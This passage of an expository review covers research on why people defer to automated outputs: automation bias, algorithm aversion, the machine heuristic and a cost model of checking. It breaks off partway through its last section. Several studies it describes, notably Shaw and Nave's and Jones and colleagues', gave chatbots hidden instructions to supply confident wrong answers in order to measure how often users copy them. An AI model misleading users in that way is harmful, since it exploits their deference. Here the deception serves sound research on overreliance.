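# Deference to Algorithmic Outputs and the Constraints That Enforce It

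## What deference to automated output is and when checking pays

Deference to an automated output means acting on it instead of on one's own judgment or another source. The output may be a route, a translation, a medical alert or a bill, and the system may be anything from a fixed formula to a chatbot. A driver defers to her satnav if she turns left because it shows a left turn, even though she remembers the other road as quicker. Psychologists began studying deference in aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the calculating and monitoring that crews used to do. It now arises wherever software proposes an answer and leaves a person to act on it.

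Much of the research deals with people who were free to check or refuse an output. Deference is enforced, by contrast, when people follow an output, whatever they believe about it, because checking or refusing it is impossible or too burdensome. Suppose a self-service till charges a traveller twice for one sandwich. He notices the error, but no assistant is in sight and his train leaves in three minutes, so he pays. Anyone who counted only payments would conclude that he accepted the total as correct. Telling him more about till errors would change nothing, since he already knows the total is wrong, but having an assistant on the shop floor would help a good deal.

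### Reliance and trust

*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) uses "reliance" narrowly, to mean compliance with an automated recommendation. A commuter who takes a navigation app's route on eight mornings out of ten has relied on it eight times, whatever he thinks of it. Trust is an attitude that depends on the user's disposition, the situation and what the user can learn about the system. A woman who believes the evening forecast of rain trusts it, even if she leaves her umbrella at home. Most experiments report reliance because it is easier to count than trust. Reliance is also slightly broader than deference, because a person who works out an answer alone and finds that it matches the output has complied with the recommendation without handing over any judgment.

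People's opinions of a decision aid don't always match how much they rely on it. Solans and colleagues had over 400 people play an online game in which they drilled for oil on a map of 1,024 cells, with 25 clicks per map. Some players had an aid that suggested where to drill next, and the researchers varied its accuracy. Players followed the aid roughly as much as its accuracy warranted. Their exit survey answers about whether the aid was acceptable varied less with its accuracy than their clicks did.

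### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. A cook shows it when he serves chicken with pink juices because the thermometer shows the right temperature. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a writer lets autocorrect turn a colleague's surname into a common noun. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" where he meant "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

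Skitka measured both with 80 students who flew simulated flights on a computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew the aid could fail and the gauges and map were always accurate. Across the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong directive on six others.

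Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce. Students without the aid, who had the same gauges but no prompts, missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, even though the gauges contradicted them and the students knew the gauges were right. One student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23.1% followed all six.

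These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed about two in three of its wrong directives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer because they overrate the machine. Skitka offers two other explanations for commission errors. People may act before checking the other instruments, or they may check them and discount what they show. The first is plausible here because the joystick task needed constant attention. Mistakes in the laboratory had no consequences for the students, and it is uncertain how well the figures apply to a working cockpit.

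The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so deference is not a mistake in itself. Researchers use the standard of appropriate reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines as accepting correct predictions and correcting incorrect ones. The writer with the spell-checker relies on it appropriately when he accepts "receive" for "recieve" and keeps his colleague's surname as he typed it. The paper defines overreliance as the share of the system's wrong predictions that a person accepts. This measure excludes correct predictions, so someone who accepts everything scores 100% but may still make fewer mistakes than someone who rejects predictions at random.

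The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the start of 2025. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Appreciation and aversion

Nor do people defer to machines everywhere. Two well-known lines of research seem to point in opposite directions.

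In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that lay people follow advice more closely when they think that it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Everyone saw the same number. Some read that it came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was the weight on advice:

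weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A person who starts at an estimate of 183, sees advice of 163 and moves to 173 has gone halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. Participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from people. They also gave the algorithm more weight when they forecast the chart position of pop songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Academic researchers who saw the materials of the attraction experiment predicted that participants would give more weight to people.

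In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were less likely to choose a statistical model after watching it forecast, even though it was more accurate than the human forecaster in all five studies. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how many airline passengers had left each US state, and then chose whether the model or a human (usually themselves) would determine their bonus. Some had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Of those who saw both forecasters at work, 83% saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even people who had seen the model win were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its forecasts.

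Participants also lost confidence in the model more readily than in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Participants' own forecasts were further off than the model's, but seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and his co-authors compare this to a driver who excuses her own bad choice of road but stops using the GPS after it makes the same mistake.

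The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The main difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants had no feedback on the algorithm's performance, and people without feedback in the 2015 studies also preferred the model or were indifferent. Preferences also depend on whose judgment the algorithm replaces. Using materials from one of the 2015 studies, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66% chose it over their own. By contrast, seventy national-security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when offered algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

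"Appreciation" is also relative. The people who guessed the man's weight moved less than halfway toward a nearly perfect estimate, so by the standard of appropriate reliance they followed it too little.

If people turn away from algorithms because they see them make errors, their aversion depends heavily on whether the errors are visible. A driver discovers a bad satnav route within the hour, but someone with a wrong credit score may never learn of the error and so has no reason to lose confidence in the score. Giving people some control over the output can also reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

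### What a user needs in order to refuse

To reject wrong automated outputs and keep sound ones, a user needs some indication of how reliable they are and an alternative to relying on them. She must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing.

An indicator of reliability is anything that helps a user tell a sound output from an unsound one, such as a confidence statement, a source she can open, or a number she can compare with her own records. An alternative channel is another route to an answer or a remedy, such as a person at a counter, a second source, or an appeal. The cost of refusal is what the user loses by rejecting the output, whether time, money, job security, or access to a service.

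Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose a driver receives an automated parking charge for an afternoon when his car was in a repair shop. He knows the charge is wrong because he has the repair bill, and there is a form for appeals. But an appeal forfeits the discount for early payment, and he cannot risk owing the full sum, so he pays. A cheaper appeal could help him where better information would not, but it would not help someone who had no way of knowing that the charge was wrong.

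The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about firms, organisations and states, provides terms for this situation. People who are dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Among alternative channels, a second source of answers is a form of exit, and an appeal is a form of voice. Whatever a person would lose by refusing an output discourages her from using either. Where both are missing or she would lose too much by using them, she can think an output plainly wrong and still comply, because she has no workable way to act on her disbelief.

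A software supplier, or an agency that uses the software, may cite a low number of complaints as a sign that an automated system's outputs are sound. That inference is justified only if users can stop using the system or object without too much difficulty. If they can't, the records look the same whether users are satisfied or trapped.

Having all three does not guarantee good judgment. The players in the oil game used the aid sensibly. They saw the yield of each cell as soon as they clicked on it, could drill where they liked, and lost nothing by ignoring a suggestion. The students in Skitka's simulator had accurate gauges and were equally free to ignore the aid, but most of them followed its wrong directives.

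### An invented example: check or accept

In an invented example, a clerk receives 100 outputs from a system, 10 of them wrong. She must act on each output unless a check shows it is wrong. Acting on a wrong output costs 50. Checking an output costs 10, and checks catch 80% of errors.

If the clerk accepts everything, she acts on all 10 wrong outputs and loses 500. If she checks everything, she spends 1,000 on checks, catches 8 errors, and loses 100 on the 2 she misses, for a total of 1,100. Accepting everything saves her 600, so a clerk who never checks may have understood her position well.

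A single output shows why. A check on it saves, on average, 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4, and costs 10. In general, checking pays only when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of a check

With these numbers, checking every output would be worthwhile only if a wrong output caused a loss of more than 125 or a check cost less than 4.

If the clerk now has an indicator that flags 20 of the outputs, including 8 of the 10 errors, the error rate among the flagged outputs is 40%. Checking one of them saves 16 on average and still costs 10, while checking one of the other 80 saves only 1. She therefore checks the flagged 20 for 200, catches 6.4 errors on average, and loses 180 on the 3.6 that remain. The total falls to 380. Checking 20 outputs at random would have brought it to 620, so the gain comes from knowing which outputs to check.

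If she has no way to check, the flag leaves her with twenty suspicions she can't resolve. She acts on everything, and the total is 500 again.

So far a refusal has cost her nothing. Now suppose each refusal costs her 60, perhaps because a manager docks her pay for departing from the system. Even when she is certain that an output is wrong, acting on it costs only 50, so she is better off accepting it. Checking is then pointless, and the total returns to 500, although the indicator works as well as before.

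The cost of refusal can do its work well below 60. Each error that she catches now saves her only the loss minus the cost of refusing, and the condition becomes

error rate × catch rate × (loss − cost of refusal) > cost of a check

For the flagged outputs, this fails as soon as a refusal costs more than 18.75. If a refusal costs between 18.75 and 50, the clerk would still refuse an output that somebody showed her was wrong, but she would not look for errors herself. An employer could therefore end nearly all checking with a fairly mild penalty, without any rule against overriding the system.

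### Whether people calculate

The example assumes a user who knows the error rate and uses it to decide whether checking is worthwhile. There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies, with 731 participants, in which people picked the true exit of a maze from four candidates with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often as the mazes grew harder and checking took more effort. The researchers then added a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. This made no difference in the small and medium mazes. In the largest, where spotting a breached wall is much quicker than tracing a route unaided, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos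 and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, though picking a maze exit on a screen is very different from deciding somebody's treatment or benefits.

A larger experiment supports only half of this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, as the formula predicts when checking takes more effort. But a bonus for accuracy, which should have made catching errors more worthwhile, had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, with sceptics finding more of the errors. This fits the formula if sceptics assume a higher error rate, but they may simply look harder without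 estimating anything.

Many users, then, do not calculate whether checking pays, or consider only the effort it takes. Some rely on the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are accurate, objective and unbiased. Others accept an answer with hardly any scrutiny, which recent work on chatbots calls cognitive surrender. These habits can keep the clerk's cost at 500 when an indicator and a cheap check would have reduced it to 380. If she has no way to check, her cost is 500 however carefully she thinks.

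## The machine heuristic and machine agency

The idea of the machine heuristic comes from S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of communication technology at Pennsylvania State University. He wanted to know how people decide what to believe when they see far more on their screens than they could check. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) proposed that they rely partly on features of the interface. MAIN stands for modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity (how much users can act on the material) and navigability (how they move around in it). Any of these can provide a cue that brings to mind a rule of thumb about credibility.

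The machine heuristic belongs under agency. Suppose a news site prints "selected by algorithm" above its headlines. A reader notices the label, recalls her belief that machines have no opinions, and takes the selection to be unbiased, even though she has learned nothing about how the algorithm works. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, describe this sequence as "if-then-therefore": if a person recognises the source as AI, then the heuristic comes to mind, and therefore her judgment shifts.

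Each step can fail. The reader may overlook the label, hold no such belief about machines, or remember that last week's selection was poor. The label may also trigger what researchers call a negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are too rigid for anything that needs nuance. An experiment that only shows people a label and records their judgment can't distinguish these possibilities, and if the label can push judgment either way, almost any result will seem to fit. Researchers in the field therefore recommend measuring the cue, the belief and the judgment separately.

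### The cue route and the action route

Sundar extended his theory to AI in *Rise of Machine Agency* (2020), which describes two routes by which a system affects its users. The cue route works through what users infer from the presence of a machine. The action route works through what the system lets them do or does for them. A writer who trusts autocorrect because "the software knows how to spell" is responding to a cue. If she has spent a month accepting some corrections and undoing others, and has noticed that it mangles surnames, she has formed her opinion through the action route.

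Machine agency is the degree to which a system, rather than its user, decides what happens. A spell-checker that underlines a word has little. Autocorrect, which replaces the word, has more, and a program that also sends the message has more still. Sundar sees a tension between the convenience people gain and the control they lose. But an undo button or a ten-second delay before sending gives the writer some control back without making the program less useful.

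The way people defer changes as machine agency rises. A writer defers to a spell-checker by accepting its suggestion, and to autocorrect by leaving alone a change she may not have noticed. Once the program has sent the message, she has nothing left to accept or reject. Her opinion of machines then no longer affects the outcome, though it may have affected her decision to install the program.

### Card numbers and beliefs about machines

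In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) tested the cue route with 160 people who booked a flight through a chat window, some with a human agent and others with a machine. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* adds details of the design. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details, and they reported whether they intended to give them. Their responses to five statements about dealing with machines measured their belief in the heuristic.

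People were more willing to give their card details to the machine agent than to the human one, but only if they already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. These believers were no more willing than anyone else to disclose their details to the human agent, so general carelessness does not explain the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that a label can activate a belief people already hold. It bears less directly on deference, because participants only stated an intention, and handing over a card number is different from acting on an output. Sundar suggests that people who hold the belief assume machines don't gossip or plan to misuse their data. A traveller could assume this and still doubt the machine's arithmetic. The belief may also have some basis, since a human agent can copy down a card number, but Sundar warns that whoever runs the machine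 can do the same.

*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, found that signs that an algorithm had chosen the videos helped to build a positive attitude to them. But where those signs were present, people with greater trust in machines had a more negative attitude to the recommendations. The paper suggests that the signs raised their expectations too high. This would also explain why the result differs from the one for flight bookings, since viewers can quickly tell that a video is dull, but travellers who hand over a card learn nothing during the experiment about how safe it is.

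Researchers who want to compare such results need a common measure of the belief. Yang and Sundar (2024) developed one in *Machine heuristic* through three surveys. They drafted items from their definition of the concept and from an open-ended survey of 270 people. They then gave the items to 448 people to see which answers varied together, and to another 411 to check that the pattern held. The resulting seven-item scale measures how strongly a person assumes that machines perform better.

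The surveys also produced six sets of descriptive labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The seven items are reflective, meaning that they are effects of the underlying belief, so someone who holds it strongly should tend to agree with all of them. The labels are formative, meaning that they are components of the belief, and a person can think machines are efficient without thinking they are fair. "Rigid" and "superfluous" sound negative, though a rigid system may appeal to someone who wants the same rule for everybody.

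Researchers can use this scale to measure the middle step of the "if-then-therefore" sequence, which they take for granted in many experiments. But the scale measures a person's assumption about machines in general, so a high score does not show that the assumption came to mind when she read a particular output, or that she acted on it.

### A mood meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, examined how people interpret meaningless output from a machine. They built a web page on which people wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge moved up or down at random with each word of more than four letters, but a caption described it as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was. Because the gauge skipped shorter words, it seemed to ignore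 uninformative ones such as "the" and "of".

Nearly twice as many users rated the meter accurate as inaccurate, and the median rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate". But these figures come from only twelve people, four of whom were the researchers' contacts, who tried early versions while the design was still changing. Springer and colleagues call the sample far too small for a quantitative estimate. They also had no comparison group that saw the same meter with another description, so it is unclear how much the word "algorithm" contributed to the ratings. Some of the perceived accuracy must be due to chance, since a meter that drifts at random towards one end or the other will often match the general tone of what somebody writes.

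The users' comments are more informative than their ratings. Several people tested the meter. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge go up both times, and concluded that the algorithm associated family and trust with good feelings. Another excused its errors by saying "I did not give it enough to work with". A third wrote that the text alone deserved a reading closer to neutral, but that the week had in fact been hard. Springer and colleagues take this as a sign that the user believed the meter had detected the writer's real mood beyond what the words expressed.

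The users were very well placed to reject the gauge's output. They were the best available authority on their own moods, could test the gauge by typing a word, and lost nothing by calling it wrong. Yet some treated their tests as confirmation of the caption. The action route can therefore reinforce a misleading cue when a user doesn't know what a failed test would look like. Springer and colleagues compare their users with those of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. KnowMe's users could correct its description of them but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it.

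### General trust and particular decisions

If trust in machines as such produces deference, people who trust machines more should defer to them more, whatever the task. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) looked for this pattern in a survey of 610 people. "Algority" is the paper's word for a person's tendency to grant algorithms an authority that might otherwise go to human experts. Respondents first rated statements about trust in automation, the performance of automated systems, and respect for authority. They then answered questions about imagined situations, such as whether to follow a navigation system's route or a friend's, and whether AI or people should judge a criminal case.

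Trust in automation correlated weakly with deference in most of these situations. The correlation was 0.16 for choosing a route and for judging creditworthiness, 0.18 for criminal judgment, and 0.26 for willingness to see AI replace experts. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that trust and deference have in common, about 3% to 7%. The link was about as strong for choosing a route as for criminal judgment, although the paper's abstract emphasises high-stakes decisions such as criminal justice.

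People who valued respect for authority more were, if anything, slightly less inclined to let AI judge a criminal case (a correlation of −0.11). All of these results come from a rather particular sample, recruited by word of mouth, starting with computer science students at a university in Milan. Over 60% of the respondents were under 26, and they answered between November 2022 and January 2024. A one-off survey also can't establish that trust causes deference.

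Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, examined the question as a trade of control for results. They asked people to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, and told them what each would deliver. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. For each adviser, the offered return was either 3% or 21%, and the participant either made the final decision or had the money moved automatically. Participants marked their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

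The average was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. The promised return mattered a great deal. The average was 4.97 when the algorithm offered 21% and 2.57 when it offered 3%. Control mattered much less. The average was 3.99 when the algorithm gave the investor the final say and 3.49 when it did not. In a second experiment, where participants had a real pound to invest, control made no significant difference.

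The third experiment was about dating, and here control carried more weight. A claimed matching accuracy of 95% instead of 75% raised the average for the algorithm from 2.89 to 4.19, while a final say over the match raised it from 2.66 to 4.36. People also had a slight preference for the human matchmaker. (The abstract counts 841 participants across the three experiments, but the samples of 211, 210 and 210 in the paper add up to 631.)

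These results suggest that people will give up control if they get enough in return, and that they require less for an investment than for a date. They also suggest that the label "algorithm" has little influence on people who know what each adviser offers. But the participants learned this from a table in which the researchers compared the two advisers side by side, and they could not check it. Outside the laboratory, an investor may have only the word "algorithm" and an advertisement to judge by.

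### Rival explanations

*Rise of Machine Agency* and related research have much in common with a more general idea in social psychology, that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid careful thought when a shortcut is available. Saving effort might even fully explain why people defer to machines. An accountant who accepts a spreadsheet's figure to avoid half an hour of checking needs no opinion about machines, and she might accept a colleague's figure for the same reason. Tri-System Theory, a recent account of reasoning with AI, builds on a similar idea.

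Deference can also be justified. When a forecasting model is more accurate than its user, she can reasonably follow it based on a fair idea of its record, without relying on the machine heuristic. The investors who preferred a promised 21% to 3% did roughly this, provided the promise was sound.

Another explanation for deference is social. *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, 2022) defines the term as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. This idea of legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described authority as leadership that people accept as rightful and follow without coercion. Algorithms gain this authority from developers who present them as impartial, regulators who permit them, and users who trust both the code and the people who maintain it.

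Lustig studied deference to algorithms among users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that uses a network of computers instead of a bank to verify transactions. In interviews and a survey, these users preferred the algorithm's authority to that of conventional institutions, which they considered untrustworthy. They were well informed about the code, often thought about ways to improve it, and accepted that human judgment had to supplement it. Their deference thus depended partly on their distrust of those institutions, which measuring their belief in machines or their effort would not have revealed.

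These explanations lead to different expectations about what people do after they have seen a system make a mistake.

| Explanation | After a visible error | Does it matter that the source is a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine heuristic | Confidence falls steeply, most of all among people who expected perfection | Yes |
| Saving effort | Little changes unless the error makes checking seem worth the trouble | No |
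| Justified deference | Confidence falls as far as the system's record warrants, and people keep using it while it remains better than the alternative | Not if a human has the same record |
| Socially granted authority | The group's reaction decides, and people may repair or supervise the system instead of leaving it | Yes, if they distrust the human institution it replaces |

### Disappointment after an error

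Jones-Jang and Park argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion, the loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, are successive stages of the same process. People expect a machine to perform perfectly, and when it fails they judge it more harshly than they would a person. In their first experiment, 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that was lost. Some read that the surgeon or jury was human, and others that it was an "AI Robot". On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the fairness of the human decisions 2.72 on average and that of the AI decisions 2.28.

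That gap of 0.44 is the sum of several effects. Readers thought the AI had performed less consistently, which accounted for 0.10 of it. They also thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which made them more lenient and narrowed the gap by 0.03. The remaining 0.37 has some other cause, and one possibility is the wording of the story, in which the human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree and the robot had no credentials. "Consistently" is also an odd word to apply to a single operation, as Jones-Jang and Park acknowledge.

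In their second experiment, Jones-Jang and Park varied expectations directly. Another 599 people read about losing a lawsuit or failing a job interview after experts had put the chance of success at either 97% or 50%. When it was 50%, readers judged human and AI decisions about equally fair. When it was 97%, they judged the AI clearly more harshly, while their view of the human hardly changed. This is consistent with people holding machines to a standard of perfection. But in the interview story, the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, given her experience and qualifications, not the interviewer's accuracy. Jones-Jang and Park also assumed that the label brought the machine heuristic to mind, without measuring whether it did. And they asked about fairness, so the results don't show whether readers would have relied on the AI again.

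A steep fall in confidence can also be reasonable. Suppose a woman tries a new tool that she thinks is probably good, meaning right 97% of the time. She allows a one-in-ten chance that it is a dud, right only half the time. Overall she expects about 92% of its answers to be right. Then its first answer is wrong. A dud gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and a good tool only 3% of the time, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the probability that she has a good tool is now

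(0.9 × 0.03) ÷ (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35

She now expects only about 66% of its answers to be right. She has not assumed that machines are perfect, and she would reason the same way about a new colleague. If the tool had first given her twenty right answers in a row, the same mistake would hardly have changed her opinion.

Disappointment is therefore evidence for the machine heuristic only if it exceeds what the system's record justifies. The people who read Jones-Jang and Park's stories had no record to judge from. Many participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies declined to use the model even after seeing it outperform the human. An expectation of perfection could explain that choice more easily than justified deference could, although the studies did not measure that expectation.

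High expectations of automated systems may be closely related to harsh judgments of their errors. Milella and Cabitza's scale for beliefs about automated performance includes both "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance" and "If an automated system makes a mistake, then it is completely useless". Someone who agrees with both would presumably follow a system without question until she noticed an error, then stop using it. The survey combined such items into a single score and did not ask anyone to react to an error, so it does not show how common this pattern is. The mood meter's users show that people may also excuse a mismatch instead of counting it as an error.

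### What the experiments separate

The flight-booking experiment suggests that people don't defer to machines only to save effort, since typing a card number takes the same effort whether a person or a machine asks for it. Some participants may have had good reasons to think the machine was safer, so their deference could still have been justified. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, effort did make a difference, even though every suggestion came from an AI.

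The behavior of the students in Skitka's flight simulator also fits the effort account better than the machine heuristic, because they were busy with the joystick and followed an aid whose accuracy they underestimated. In the investment experiments, by contrast, people had clear information and little to do except compare it, and the promised return influenced them more than the label did.

None of these studies isolates the effect of socially granted authority. To test it, researchers would have to show two groups the same machine making the same errors and vary only what respected members of each group thought of it. The evidence suggests that the other explanations apply under different conditions. A label has the most influence when people know little else about a system, and the effort of checking matters most when they are busy or the check is laborious. A user's knowledge of the system's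 record can outweigh both, though seeing the system make a mistake may outweigh its record.

These explanations all concern people who are in some sense willing to follow a machine, but the workers in Lustig's first example may not be. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, algorithms help determine which tasks a worker sees. A worker who needs the money may follow the system without believing its power is legitimate. By Weber's definition, she is then not under authority, because she has no real choice.

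Milella and Cabitza open their paper with a sketch from the comedy series *Little Britain USA*. A child arrives at a hospital for a routine procedure, and the admissions clerk proposes a joint replacement. When the mother protests, the clerk answers that "the computer says no". The machine heuristic might explain the clerk's behaviour, but it can't explain the mother's position. She already knows that the computer is wrong and needs someone at the hospital who can correct the record.

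## A chatbot that gives wrong answers on purpose

Participants in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) could ignore a chatbot without penalty, unlike the mother at the hospital desk, who knows that the computer is wrong and can do nothing about it. The participants often copied the chatbot's mistakes anyway. The paper, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, covers three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one question. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, meaning that they recorded their predictions in advance.

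### Seven questions and a hidden prompt

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that occurs to them. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions because many people have seen the originals.

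Some participants had a chat window next to each question, with ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Shaw and Nave had given it hidden instructions that, at random, made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, which for the bat and ball would be 10 cents. The wrong answers sounded confident and, like the right ones, came with a short explanation. On any other subject, the chatbot worked as usual. Participants could use it as much as they liked or not at all, and they typed the final answer themselves.

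A participant could therefore judge the chatbot's reliability only by its explanation, which she could check for herself. If she rejected its answer, she only had to work one out on her own, and the sums are no harder than splitting a restaurant bill.

In Study 1, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on just over half of the questions, and then followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when its instructions made it give right answers and 31.5% when its instructions made it give wrong ones. Both figures include questions on which they never opened the chat.

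Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, with an average confidence of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access got roughly 51% of the questions right. Access therefore raised accuracy by five or six points and confidence by nearly twelve. People who happened to face more faulty trials were not significantly less confident.

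### How much harm the wrong answers did

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw called people's readiness to surrender to the chatbot "pretty shocking". But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach unaided, so the 79.8% figure includes anyone who had already thought of 10 cents before seeing it in the chat window.

The comparison with people who had no chatbot gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the trials, but people asked for it on only 52.8% of them. If a chat window that nobody opens has no effect, the whole loss comes from the trials on which people did ask, and there it amounts to

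14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

When people asked the chatbot for an answer and got a wrong one, they copied it about 80 times out of 100. On balance, about 27 of those 80 copied answers replaced a correct answer that they would otherwise have given. They would probably have got the other 53 or so questions wrong anyway, so the harm is about a third of what the follow rate suggests.

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to copy its mistakes. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust (roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth) multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. This link is far stronger than the weak correlations in Milella and Cabitza's survey, whose respondents only imagined the situations. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered the trust a participant reported.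 People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test copied fewer mistakes.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each question. Everyone had access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as the baseline. On that question, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People under time pressure did not clearly rely on the chatbot more than people with unlimited time. They opened it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time, and followed 72.3% of its wrong advice, compared with 74.6%. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With a correct chatbot, they did much better than people who worked alone with unlimited time.

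In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half of it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often than the control group (92.2% vs. 87.6%). If feedback had only made them less willing to rely on the chatbot, as seeing a model make errors did in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, they should have rejected more of its correct answers too. At least some of them must have been checking individual answers.

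Study 3 combined money and feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback seems the more likely cause. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from paying people a bonus for accuracy, while Jones, Wong and colleagues found that feedback made a large difference (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

This study is the closest thing to an independent test of Shaw and Nave's result. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. Hidden instructions determined which option the assistant supported. Depending on the participant, it supported the correct option every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

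With feedback, people accepted answers from a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, which five conversations with an assistant that was always wrong did not provide on their own. Participants had to talk to the assistant, while those in Shaw and Nave's study did not have to use theirs, so the study is not a replication.

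Shaw and Nave report that, across their three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong advice they asked for. This is lower than the 79.8% in Study 1, mainly because participants in Study 3 who received money and feedback copied far fewer mistakes. Both groups in Study 2 also copied slightly fewer. People rejected the wrong advice and answered correctly on another 19.7% of the pooled trials, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer on the remaining 7.1%.

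The paper also describes correct answers as over 16 times greater when the chatbot was right. That figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model. In percentage terms, the people with access in Study 1 were a little more than twice as likely to be correct when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave interpret these results with an extension of dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. The theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents for the ball. System 2, if it gets involved at all, checks that answer by adding up the prices, which come to $1.20.

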